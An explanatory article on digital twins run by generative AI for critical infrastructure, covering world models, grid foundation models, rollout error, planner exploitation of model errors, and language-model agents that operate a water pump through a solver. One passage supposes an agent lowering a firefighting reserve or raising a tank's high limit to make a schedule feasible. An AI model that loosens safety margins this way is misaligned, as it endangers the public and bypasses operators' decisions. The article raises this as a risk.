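# Digital twins run by generative AI: autonomous operation of critical infrastructure and its risks

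## What is a digital twin, and when does it control anything?

A digital twin is a computer model of a physical system. It uses live measurements from the system to stay up to date, and it may send commands back. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a jet engine, a factory, a power grid or a waterworks. Most twins help people monitor a plant, forecast wear, or test a change before making it.

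Digital twins raise a safety question of their own when the plant is part of critical infrastructure and the twin's output reaches the equipment without a person in between. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure endangers the public, such as electricity, water, transport, telecommunications and large computing facilities. Developers are now adding generative AI to twins, both to predict what a plant will do and to choose how to respond, which makes it easier for twins to control equipment directly.

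### Origins

*Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI is used at each stage of a digital twin's life, traces the practice to NASA in the 1960s, before the term existed. The best-known case it cites is Apollo 13, where simulations on the ground helped bring the crew home. Michael Grieves set out the formal idea in 2002, in a talk at the University of Michigan about managing a product from design to disposal. He described a real space, a virtual space and the data flowing between them.

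The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010, when NASA was drawing up technology roadmaps, according to the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). NASA meant a simulation of a vehicle, fed with sensor updates and fleet history, that would "mirror the life of its flying twin". Two older techniques already contained most of this. Weather forecasters have long corrected their models with new observations, and in model predictive control, a controller uses a model to choose its next action, measures the result and repeats the process.

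### Models, shadows and twins

For example, a town water tank might have a floor area of 100 m², a height of 5 m, and a high limit of 4.5 m, above which the water should not rise. If a pump delivers 360 m³ per hour and the town draws 300 m³, the surplus of 60 m³ per hour spreads over 100 m² of floor, so the level rises by 0.6 m per hour.

A spreadsheet with these figures is a digital model. Somebody typed the numbers in, and they stay the same when the tank changes. If a level sensor feeds the software automatically, the result is a digital shadow, which follows the tank but has no effect on it. A digital twin, in the strict sense, also sends signals back automatically, so a change in the software changes what the pump does. Kritzinger and Karner (2018) sorted the research on factories into these three categories in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*.

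| | Data from plant to software | Data from software to plant | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | A spreadsheet of the tank's dimensions and flows |
| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand | A screen that shows the live level |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic | Software that reads the level and adjusts the pump |

Few people keep to these definitions. Kritzinger and Karner found plenty of work on models and shadows but little on true twins. Fuller, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Twin*, compared the level of integration that each of a set of publications claimed with the level it had. A digital shadow "is what is often presented as digital twin", according to *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024). San, Rasheed and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems*, object that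 dashboards and isolated simulations are still called digital twins. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026), a paper about computing spread over several sites, says that a twin is highly unlikely ever to control such a system, for cybersecurity reasons. It therefore presents a shadow, but still uses the word "twin" for it.

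Even careful definitions differ on what counts as a link from the twin back to the physical system. The National Academies require a two-way interaction but allow a person to be part of it. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) also accepts recommendations as output to the plant. Under either definition, software that only advises an operator can be a twin, but Kritzinger and Karner's scheme would classify it as a digital shadow.

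Even when a twin's commands reach the physical object automatically, a person may still choose them. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025) describes a trend towards controlling objects remotely by manipulating their twins, and gives the example of operators who command trains from an operations centre. In that example, a person chooses the command, which then travels to the train automatically. We therefore learn very little about a system's risk from the label "digital twin". It is more useful to ask which equipment the software can change, and whether anyone has to approve the change first.

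### From the sensor to the control room

Software that adjusts a real pump has to work through the plant's operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that measures and controls physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures some property of the plant and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, applies the correction, and the sensor measures the result.

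The tank's controller is a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller. Suppose it stops the pump when the level reaches 4.0 m and starts it again at 2.0 m. Those two levels are its setpoints, and with them the tank can run for weeks without a twin.

The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system sits above the local controller. It collects readings from many scattered sites, displays them to the operator in a control room, raises alarms and sends new setpoints to the local controllers. Water distribution is one of its standard uses.

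These layers work at very different speeds. ISA-95, a standard for linking factory controls with business software, sorts a company's systems into levels, and the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95 Summary* gives a time scale for each. Automatic controllers respond in fractions of a second, the management of operations takes anything from seconds to days, and business planning runs over days to months. ISA, the automation society behind the standard, puts programmable logic controllers on the second level and SCADA on the third. Applied to the tank, with a rough figure for the operator added, the layers look like this:

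| Layer | What it does at the tank | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | The sensor measures the level; the pump moves water | Continuously, with the process itself |
| Local controller | Compares the level with the setpoints and switches the pump | Fractions of a second |
| Supervisory system | Gathers readings from all sites, raises alarms, sends new setpoints | Seconds to minutes, longer for scheduling |
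| Operator | Watches the screens, approves or changes setpoints | Seconds at best, usually minutes |
| Business planning | Buys electricity, schedules major repairs | Days to months |

A twin normally connects at the supervisory layer or just above it, where the readings are already collected. It usually writes a setpoint for the local controller to follow rather than controlling the motor directly. NIST notes that control loops are sometimes nested in this way, with one loop supplying the setpoint of another. Many field devices also have enough local programming to act without instructions from the control centre. If the link to the twin fails, the tank's controller can keep switching the pump at 2.0 m and 4.0 m.

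Because these loops are nested, "closed loop" can refer to either one. The tank's local controller has always worked in a closed loop, since the level determines what the pump does and the pump changes the level. With a twin, the question is whether the outer loop is closed. In closed-loop operation, the twin's output reaches the plant and the plant's response returns as input, with no person in between. In advisory operation, the twin recommends, and a person decides and acts. One installation can mix the two. Su and colleagues imagine a grid twin that adjusts voltage by itself but lets human operators decide whether to cut off customers when power runs short.

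Speed is one reason for the pressure to close the outer loop. NIST's engineers say people may be unable to reliably meet the timing requirements of some processes, in which case automatic controllers are necessary. They also say human oversight and control are essential in most safety-critical operations. Both statements are reasonable, but they become harder to satisfy together as a dangerous process gets faster.

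### What the tank's twin stores, predicts and may command

The tank's twin stores the dimensions, the high limit, the pump's flow, the current setpoints and a history of past levels and demand. It also holds a state estimate, which is the best calculation of the plant's present condition from incomplete and noisy measurements. To see why a plain sensor reading will not do, start from the rule that governs the tank:

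new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

At noon the estimate is 3.00 m. Ten minutes later the rule gives 3.10 m, but the sensor reads 3.16 m. Ripples disturb the surface, the sensor has errors of its own, and the true demand is never exactly 300 m³ per hour, so neither figure deserves complete trust. A simple twin moves its prediction part of the way towards the reading:

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

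K lies between 0 and 1. The more engineers trust the sensor relative to the model, the closer to 1 they set K. With K = 0.5, the new estimate is 3.13 m, and the next prediction starts from that value.

A twin can also estimate quantities that no instrument measures, which the National Academies count among its basic jobs. Suppose the waterworks has no meter on the outflow, and the level rises by 0.3 m in an hour instead of 0.6 m. Only 30 m³ stayed in the tank, so 330 m³ must have left it. The town may have used all 330 m³, or it may have used 300 m³ while a burst pipe leaked the other 30 m³. The level and pump flow readings would be the same in either case.

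The twin predicts by applying the same rule repeatedly, using each predicted level as the input for the next step. Engineers call this chain of predictions a rollout. If the level is 3.0 m at noon and the pump keeps running, the twin predicts 3.6 m at one o'clock, 4.2 m at two and 4.8 m at three. The water crosses the high limit at half past two and overflows at twenty past three. If the pump is off, the town still draws 300 m³ per hour, so the level falls by 3 m per hour and the tank is empty at one o'clock. Because the tank drains five times as fast as it fills, a mistaken command to stop the pump leaves much less time for correction than a mistaken command to run it.

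The waterworks decides what the twin may command. It might give the twin no control, let it move the upper setpoint between 3.0 m and 4.3 m so that it can fill the tank before the evening peak or while electricity is cheap, or let it switch the pump directly. In advisory operation, the twin does the same calculation but only displays the result, and an operator enters the new setpoint or ignores it. If the operator takes twenty minutes to respond, the delay hardly matters while the tank is filling, because the level rises only 0.2 m, but a draining tank loses a full metre in that time.

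### The MAPE-K loop

Designers of digital twins that act often borrow a design from computing called MAPE-K. It came from IBM's effort in the early 2000s to build computer systems that would manage themselves according to an administrator's goals, which its researchers Kephart and Chess described as a grand challenge. IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004) presents the central component as a loop of four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) that share a store of knowledge. Software engineers later adopted the loop for any program that adjusts another running system.

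*Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) describes a division of labour between monitoring, analysis, planning and execution that fits the tank fairly well. Monitoring reads the level and the pump's status and updates the knowledge, which here includes the tank's dimensions, its limits and the demand history. Analysis determines whether anything needs to change, possibly using a simulation; here the rollout shows the water at 4.5 m by half past two. Planning compares the available options against the goals and picks one, such as stopping the pump at 4.0 m, which the level will reach at twenty to two. Execution sends that setpoint to the local controller. Monitoring then picks up the effect, and the loop begins again.

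The scheme helps show where a person is involved. *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (2024) uses it to distinguish shadows from twins: a shadow monitors the plant and provides data for analysis, but it isn't meant to change the plant automatically. In advisory operation the software also plans, but its plans are carried out only through a person, whereas in closed-loop operation they are carried out without one.

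MAPE-K doesn't require AI, since a handful of fixed rules can perform its four functions. San and colleagues report that twins in the process and manufacturing industries have become semi-autonomous mostly through such rules or through proportional-integral-derivative control, a standard formula that calculates a correction from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They distinguish whether a twin acts from whether it is "agentic", meaning that it formulates its own goals and plans. A twin that switches a pump at fixed levels fully controls the pump without being agentic, while a planning system may formulate goals and only write reports.

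### Where generative AI enters

Su and colleagues divide the uses of AI in twins into four stages. In the first, modelling, engineers describe the plant with physical equations, data or both. In the second, mirroring, the model becomes a running simulator that stays in step with the plant. In the third, intervening, the twin forecasts, detects faults and searches for better settings. In the fourth, autonomous management, language models and other large general-purpose models interpret goals, plan and act. For the tank, the level rule belongs to modelling, the running estimate of 3.13 m to mirroring, and the warning about half past two to intervening. Under autonomous management, somebody would type "keep the town supplied as cheaply as possible" and the software would run the pump from then on.

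A higher stage does not guarantee better control. Under the intervening stage, Su and colleagues review an early attempt to optimise a chemical reactor with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. It raised annual profit by 9.6%, while the conventional method, which combined physical equations with standard optimisation, raised it by 17.2%.

Two kinds of generative AI matter most for the last stage. One is a world model, which learns from data to predict how a system's state will change after a given action. For the tank, it would take the current level and the command "pump off" and predict the level ten minutes later, using a relation learned from past records during training rather than the rule above.

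A language-model agent is a language model, the technology behind chatbots, that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. At the waterworks, it could look up the level through the twin, request a few rollouts, then recommend or send a pump schedule.

Su and colleagues claim that these technologies turn twins into "proactive and self-improving" systems. A proactive twin acts on a forecast before the plant reaches a limit. The tank's twin can already do this with one line of arithmetic, and model predictive control has done it for far more complicated plants. Generative AI could extend this to plants too complex or too poorly understood for anyone to write the equations. Self-improvement is a much larger claim, because it means that the system changes its own model, control policy, memory or code based on its operating experience.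 The software in charge next month may therefore differ from the software that engineers tested. Su and colleagues illustrate self-improvement with an imagined data-centre agent that tries cooling strategies in simulation and gradually settles on a good one. The example explains the idea but is not evidence that it works in a plant.

According to the same survey, current world models based on language models or on diffusion, the technique behind most image generators, "do not guarantee physical fidelity or closed-loop stability", and their role in twins "remains largely exploratory". Physical fidelity means that predictions respect the laws of the plant. The level rule cannot predict a rising tank with the pump off, but a learned model might if its training records were misleading. Closed-loop stability means that successive corrections settle down instead of swinging ever wider. A twin that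 forecasts the tank well while people run the pump can still become unstable when it runs the pump itself, because each of its errors then changes the level from which it makes the next prediction.

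## How does a generative model learn to simulate a plant?

The tank's twin can make predictions because somebody knew the floor area, the pump's flow and the rule that connects them. For many plants nobody can write such a rule, or solving it takes too long to help during operation. A world model learns the plant's responses from records instead.

### From records to rollouts

Suppose that every ten minutes for several years, the waterworks has logged its tank's level, the time of day and whether the pump was running. To turn this log into a simulator, engineers start with an encoder, a neural network that converts the latest measurements into a state. The state is a list of numbers that should contain everything needed to predict what happens next. For the tank, the level and recent demand might be enough. For a power grid with thousands of sensors, the encoder learns a compressed state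 whose numbers usually have no obvious meaning.

A second network takes the state and a proposed action and outputs the state ten minutes later. The training algorithm compares this output with the log. If the log shows a level of 3.00 m with the pump on and 3.10 m ten minutes later, but the network outputs 3.25 m, the error is 0.15 m. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, then moves on to another entry. After millions of such steps, the network reproduces the regularities in the log, although no one programmed conservation of water into it.

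The model is generative if it learns the range of likely outcomes, not only a single best guess. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, describe generative models as learning the probability distribution behind their training data, which lets them draw new samples from it. A generative model of the tank could produce several evenings from the same noon level, some with heavy demand and some with light.

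A planner can now use the model to choose actions. It proposes several pump schedules, computes a rollout for each and compares the results. From 3.0 m at noon, an accurate model would give these:

| Pump over the next three hours | Predicted level at 1, 2 and 3 o'clock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On, on, on | 3.6 m, 4.2 m, 4.8 m | Exceeds the high limit |
| On, on, off | 3.6 m, 4.2 m, 1.2 m | Acceptable |
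| On, off, on | 3.6 m, 0.6 m, 1.2 m | Acceptable, but nearly empty at 2 o'clock |
| Off, on, on | Empty at 1 o'clock | The town loses its supply |

If electricity is cheapest before two o'clock, the planner picks the second schedule. It carries out only the first hour, then measures the tank level again and makes a new plan. This is model predictive control with a learned model in place of the equations. The planner also needs a value for the water left in the tank at the end of the rollout. Otherwise the second schedule looks cheap partly because the rollout stops at three o'clock, when the tank holds 24 minutes of supply.

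### Equations, learned models and hybrids

A physics simulator starts from laws that people have written down. Su and colleagues describe the usual method: engineers express fluid flow, heat or stress as differential equations, divide the plant into a grid of points, and compute an approximate solution at each point. The equations also apply to conditions that nobody has recorded. For example, the level rule correctly predicts an overflow in a tank that has never overflowed, provided its figures are right. But the computation can be slow. In *Adaptive Electromagnetic Transient-level Digital Twins for Data Centers via In-Context Learning*, Jena, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a detailed simulation of fast electrical disturbances in a data centre can take several hours per scenario.

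Hybrids try to keep some of the physics and most of the speed. A common method adds a penalty during training:

training error = (predicted level − recorded level)² + w × (violation of the water balance)²

The weight w sets how much the physics counts. The training tools that accompany *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025), a library for generating power-grid data, use this approach. They hide parts of a grid's data, train a network to fill them in, and penalise answers in which the power entering and leaving any junction does not balance. The penalty makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out. Adding more laws doesn't always help. Vergara (2026), in *Foundation Twins*, warns that a model with too many penalty terms may fail to converge or perform poorly.

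Engineers can also keep the equations and train a network only on what the equations miss. *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (2026) applies this to a grid operator's physical model that has drifted from the real system. Its test used a second simulation with deliberately altered parameters in place of the real system. In the tank example, engineers would keep the level rule and the network would learn the effect of a worn pump. This looks like the more cautious design where decent equations exist, because engineers can limit the size of the learned correction.

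A conventional solver can also apply the physical equations after the model has produced an answer. *GridSFM* (2026) describes a grid model whose answers can serve as the solver's starting point. The solver then either completes the calculation or fails to converge, which is a warning.

### Foundation models for the power grid

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Vergara proposes building a power grid's digital twin from several foundation models. One would supply measurements and forecasts, another would estimate the grid's present state, and a third would simulate its future. An optimiser based on reinforcement learning would try out actions on the simulated grid. Vergara's position paper reports no test results, and he describes power-system twins as still "a concept distant from implementation".

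Some parts of a generative plant simulator already exist. *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynGridFM, which predicts how voltages and generators behave in the ten seconds after a short circuit or a sudden change in load. It encodes each junction, generator and controller separately, so the same model can represent grids of different sizes. It then predicts how the encoded state changes over time and decodes the result into physical quantities.

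Zhao and colleagues trained the model on simulated disturbances in nine grids. On new disturbances in those grids, the median normalised squared error ranged from 0.0007 to 0.010. On a larger tenth grid it was 0.064, even after further training on 400 simulations of that grid. A prediction took three to five milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the conventional simulator took three to five seconds on one processor core. The difference in hardware favours the model, but it was still at least 67 times faster when they assumed the simulator could run perfectly in parallel on 24 cores.

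Conditions outside the training data are the harder test for a model. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) examined three released models, GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM. These models calculate a steady state, not how the grid changes over time. They find either the voltages and flows that result from a given demand or the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits. The paper compared them with the DC approximation, a simplified linear calculation that a useful model ought to beat.

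| Test | Model | Near training conditions | Far from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer power lines | GENCO, fine-tuned on the test grid | 7.6 times more accurate than DC | More than 2 times less accurate at ten times the length |
| Longer power lines | LUMINA | 5 times more accurate | 1.8 times less accurate at six times the length |
| Load raised to the grid's limit | LUMINA | 2.5 times more accurate | 16 times less accurate |
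| Load raised to the grid's limit | GridSFM | More accurate | Still more accurate |

The range of loads in the training data explains much of the difference in the last two rows. The test grid reached its limit at 1.31 times the normal load, while GridSFM's training data went up to 1.20 times and LUMINA's to 1.01. Results were harder to predict on grids absent from training. LUMINA was 17 times less accurate than the DC approximation on a grid whose size, structure and other measured properties all lay within its training range. An operator can't assume that a model will work on a grid just because the grid resembles those it was trained on.

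### Language models that act as the twin

An ordinary neural network has a fixed set of inputs, so if the waterworks installs a second pump, engineers have to redesign the network and train it again. *Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models* (Amad, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) avoids this by using an off-the-shelf language model as the simulator. Its system, CALM-DT, stores records of similar cases along with plain-language descriptions of the variables. It retrieves the most relevant records, puts them in a prompt with the recent history of the case at hand, and has the language model write the next state. It then adds that state to the history and repeats the process. Engineers train the retrieval component once, at the start, and after that they only need to describe a new variable to add it.

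Amad and colleagues tested CALM-DT on patients rather than plants. In three-year predictions for people with cystic fibrosis, its mean squared error was 55.3, compared with 65.1 for the best of eight other methods. On simulated lung tumours, it roughly tied with the strongest competitor. They then introduced Ivacaftor, a drug absent from the earlier records. The language model could use the new variable as an input immediately. With no information about the drug's effects, the error for patients taking it was 59.7. A short description reduced the error to 54.4, and records from the first treated patients reduced it to 50.4.

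The weaknesses that Amad and colleagues list are serious for a plant. The language model may invent sudden spikes, produce values that break known constraints or handle numbers imprecisely, and it is slower than other twins. A doctor can question an invented spike on a patient's chart, but in a closed loop the spike could switch a pump on or off without a person checking it first.

Jena and colleagues applied in-context adaptation to a simulated data centre power supply. They trained the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, on electrical waveforms instead of text, using 1,000 simulated configurations of the supply. When the configuration changes, the twin receives 36 samples recorded just after a disturbance and predicts the voltages and currents that follow, without retraining. They report that it was more accurate than three models that could not adapt. The tests were also simulated,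 and assumed that the battery never ran down and that the outside grid's voltage stayed steady. In use, the twin could not predict the very start of a disturbance, because it would first have to collect its 36 samples.

### Language models trained on an environment's responses

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the same training works on logs of actions and results. A model that learns to predict the result that follows an action becomes a world model, while one that learns to predict the action that follows a result becomes a policy, which chooses actions.

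In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in text-only environments, including household chores, science experiments and an online shop. They recorded tens of thousands of attempts by GPT-4o and trained two small open models on these records to predict each environment's next response. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the true response exactly 99.9% of the time for the chores, 98.6% for the experiments and 79% for the shop. The best general-purpose model they tried, given three examples in its prompt, reached only 77% for the chores and 73% for the experiments, so training on the environment's own logs made predictions much more accurate.

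Li and colleagues also had agents complete whole tasks inside the learned simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. For the chores, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as actions chosen in the real environment, averaged over seven agents. For the shop, they succeeded only 67% as often, because its search results were too varied to simulate well. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the figure for GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%. The tank's level sensor helps in the same way, since each reading replaces part of a drifting prediction with a measurement. The chores and the shop follow discrete rules, though, so correctly predicting a sentence about a drawer is little evidence that a model can predict a pressure to within 1%.

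### How errors grow over a rollout

Even small errors matter when each prediction feeds the next. A simulator with a 99% chance of being right at each step has only about a 61% chance of completing fifty steps without a mistake, if the mistakes are independent.

For continuous quantities there is a simple bound. Let e be the largest error the model can make in one step from a correct starting state. Let L be the sensitivity, the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference between two starting states. After one step the error is at most e. During the next step that error can grow to L × e, and the model adds a fresh error of up to e. After three steps the total is at most e × (1 + L + L²), and after n steps:

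error ≤ e × (Lⁿ − 1) ÷ (L − 1), or n × e when L = 1

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this kind for models that predict probabilities, given a fixed sequence of actions.

For the tank, L is 1, so an estimate that is 10 cm too high stays 10 cm too high if nothing corrects it. If the town's demand rises to 360 m³ per hour and the twin assumes the pump delivers the same amount, it predicts a steady level of 3.0 m. If the pump actually delivers 5% more, the extra 18 m³ per hour raises the level by 0.18 m each hour. After ten hours, unless the local controller has stopped the pump, the water is at 4.8 m, which is 1.8 m above the prediction and over the high limit. If an accurate sensor resets the estimate every hour, the error never exceeds 0.18 m. With the half-way correction from the earlier example (K = 0.5), the error settles at 0.36 m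 just before each correction and 0.18 m just after.

The error bound varies between plants. With the same one-step error of 0.18 and ten steps, it is 0.8 when L = 0.8 and 4.7 when L = 1.2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends short rollouts to limit this accumulated error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another remedy, limiting the learned model's sensitivity during training. If the plant is more sensitive than that limit, however, the model's one-step error will be larger.

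The bound describes the worst case, in which all errors push the same way. Random errors partly cancel, so ten independent errors of typical size 0.18 m add up to about 0.57 m. An error in the pump flow doesn't cancel, because it pushes the level in the same direction every hour. The value of e also has to hold in every state the rollout reaches. Engineers usually measure the average error on records like the training data, but the error in an unfamiliar state may be far larger.

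### Why planning makes model error worse

A planner searches for actions that the model scores highly, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. If a planner compares 100 equally worthless pump schedules, and the model's error in scoring each one is random with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the model is right on average. But the planner picks the schedule with the highest score, which on average overstates its value by about 2.5 standard deviations. The figure is about 1.5 with 10 schedules and about 3.2 with 1,000, so searching more schedules makes the chosen one look better without improving it.

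Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) estimates that when N plans have similar real value and independent errors of size σ, the planner overestimates the winner's value by about σ√(2 log N). For 100 plans the formula gives 3.0σ, which is somewhat high, but its relative error shrinks as N grows. If σ is small compared with the real differences between plans, the planner still chooses well. Errors common to every plan don't affect the choice. A mistake in the electricity supplier's fixed daily charge, for example, changes every schedule's cost by the same amount.

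In practice, a model's errors are largest where data are scarce, and the search tends to favour plans in those regions. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, shows that planning favours plans the model overvalues, typically ones its data do not cover. The tank's log could cause the same problem. Its controller always stops the pump at 4.0 m, so the log contains no case of the pump running above that level. A network might learn that the water never rises past 4.0 m. A planner allowed to switch the pump directly could then schedule a full night of cheap pumping, because no rollout would show an overflow.

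Good results on ordinary test data don't rule this out. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) examines robots whose planners use a learned scorer to judge plans. One scorer was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its ranking of the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. The experiment concerned learned goals rather than learned physics, but engineers likewise need to test a physics model on the plans that a planner will select.

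A stronger optimiser may not always exploit a learned model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with ones that sample plans at random, and found no clear sign that the gradient-based planners exploited the model more. All the planners predicted more reward than they achieved, and the gap grew with the length of the plan. Part of the overestimate came from how the model was trained to value future rewards.

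*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second performs better in the real environment. The paper proves that for large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equal. The practical effect may be small, because the reversed policies may differ only slightly and a planner may never choose between them. For engineers who can tolerate small reversals, the paper also derives a planning horizon within which larger ones cannot occur.

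### Why emergencies are the hardest states to learn

Operators try to keep plants out of emergencies, so a well-run plant has very few records of them. Suppose a plant spends one hour a year in an emergency, and the model's error in that hour is 100 times its usual size. The average error over the year rises by only about 1%. That hour therefore has little effect on training or on a test based on averages, although it may matter most.

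Simulated training data can have the same gap. Zhao and colleagues generated disturbances at 80% to 120% of normal load. They discarded the 26% of attempts, mostly at high load, in which the initial power-flow calculation found no solution, but kept cases in which generators fell out of step. Vergara reports that two common types of generative model can miss demand peaks when they produce artificial energy data, so engineers who use them to fill out the records may not get the events they wanted to add.

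The physics often changes in these states too. As a grid approaches its loading limit, each small increase in demand causes a larger fall in voltage than the last, and beyond the limit no steady solution exists. Jolotia and Pareek found that GENCO, trained on the flatter part of this curve, predicted a much gentler fall. Its errors at the limit were 100 to 1,000 times those within the training range. GridSFM still produced generator settings beyond the limit.

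Engineers can stage failures in a simulator and add them to the training data. It also helps if the data includes varied behaviour. Li and colleagues first trained a simulator only on GPT-4o's attempts and found it unreliable for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini. The actions that GPT-4o-mini chose in the simulator succeeded in reality only 49% as often as usual. With training data from four different agents, the figure rose to 81%. A plant's log of competent operators is similarly biased, because it contains few of the mistakes that a new controller might make. Retraining on the plant's own operation can fill some gaps, though it may introduce new errors.

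### What uncertainty estimates and physical checks can detect

One way to get a warning is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their predictions. The predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful, and disagreement suggests that the networks are extrapolating. But all the networks learn from the same log, so if no record shows the tank's pump running above 4.0 m, five networks may make the same wrong prediction.

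*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) measured how well such signals detect altered trajectories in a simple robot task. The score is how often an altered trajectory received a higher warning value than a genuine one, and guessing would give 0.5. Disagreement among five networks scored 0.828, while the gap between the proposed next position and the networks' average prediction scored 0.982. The test favoured the second signal because each alteration changed either the positions or the commands and left the other unchanged. The paper also warns that the absence of an alarm does not certify that an action is safe.

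Physical checks can detect predictions that break a known law. A water balance would catch a prediction that a tank will rise with the pump off and no other inflow, but it would miss one that conserves water and gets the town's demand wrong. Engineers can also run a weaker check by comparing a two-hour prediction made in one step with one made in two one-hour steps, but agreement shows only that the model is consistent with itself.

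A check can miss a model's growing error, as happened with LUMINA. Its inputs leave out the electrical properties of the power lines, so its answer stayed the same as Jolotia and Pareek made the lines longer. The error in the generator settings grew, but the power imbalance in that answer, which an operator could calculate without knowing the correct solution, remained at 136 MW throughout. Checking the wrong quantity can also mislead. After Jolotia and Pareek added a short line that ran at about 90% of its rated capacity, GridSFM's error in generation cost was only 1.1%, but nearby generators exceeded their limits on reactive power, which supports the grid's voltage, by several times the permitted range.

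Running a conventional solver on the model's output catches more errors. Above 90% of the loading limit, the solver could not find a valid grid state from any of LUMINA's answers. Running the solver uses up some of the time the learned model was meant to save, and the check still depends on the solver having the right data about the plant. A physics check also cannot supply a missing goal. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that planning can fail even when the model predicts the physical consequences correctly. If the tank planner's goals do not include keeping a reserve for firefighting, a correct prediction that the tank will be nearly empty will not raise an alarm.

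## How does a language-model agent operate a plant through its twin?

An engineer can write a firefighting reserve into a planner's goals in advance. With a language-model agent, an operator can instead ask for the reserve in a sentence, and the agent has to work out how to run the pump to maintain it.

### From an instruction to the pump

Suppose that at noon, with the tank at 3.0 m, the operator types: "Run the pump as cheaply as you can until three, but keep enough water for the fire brigade." The pump's controller can't use this sentence. Neither can a solver, a program that finds the best answer to a precisely stated mathematical problem. The agent first has to supply:

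- the variables, here whether the pump is on or off in each of the three hours
- the limits, here a level of at most 4.5 m and at least 1.5 m, if the fire regulations require 150 m³ in reserve
- the objective, here the lowest electricity cost

The agent looks up the regulation and the electricity prices, reads the level from the twin and passes the problem to the solver, which finds no solution because every hourly schedule breaks a limit. Of the two schedules that come closest, one ends at 4.8 m, above the high limit, and the other at 1.2 m, below the reserve.

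A conventional optimiser stops here, and a person decides what to do. An agent can change the problem and try again. It could let the pump switch every half hour, lower the reserve to 1.2 m, or raise the high limit to 4.8 m. The solver will find a schedule in each case. It cannot distinguish half-hourly switching, which only adds some wear to the pump, from the other two changes, which reduce a safety margin.

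With half-hourly switching, the pump can run until 2:00, stop until 2:30 and then run until 3:00. The level goes from 4.2 m down to 2.7 m and back up to 3.0 m. The agent sends the first command to the local controller, then reads the level to check that it matches the prediction. If demand is higher than expected, the agent solves the problem again.

*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes a similar cycle in a working program, AgentiGrid. The agent studies power grids in simulation and does not control a real one. Each round, ordinary software writes a prompt with the user's goal word for word, a table of earlier attempts and a summary of the latest result. The language model outputs commands from a fixed list, such as changing a generator's output or disconnecting a line. The software rejects commands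 that don't fit the grid and returns the error message to the model. It applies valid commands to a copy of the grid's data, runs a solver on the copy, checks for violated limits and condenses the results into 15 to 30 lines for the next prompt. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished, a critical error occurs or the program reaches its round limit.

Each reply from the model takes 20 to 30 seconds, while a basic power-flow simulation takes about 0.02 seconds. For these simulations, AgentiGrid therefore lets the model propose up to eight variants at once and runs them in parallel. The delay hardly matters when planning tomorrow's generation, but it would be far too long for disconnecting a faulty line.

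### Why the agent leaves the arithmetic to a solver

Language models are unreliable at this kind of calculation on their own. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on optimal power flow, the problem of finding the best generator settings within a grid's limits. Leading models failed most of the tasks, and models trained to reason at length still failed the most complex ones.

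*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. In the paper's test on charging electric cars, a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as an agent that called a solver. Diagnosing grid faults was harder. The paper's agent fully repaired 17 of 39 simulated cases and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%.

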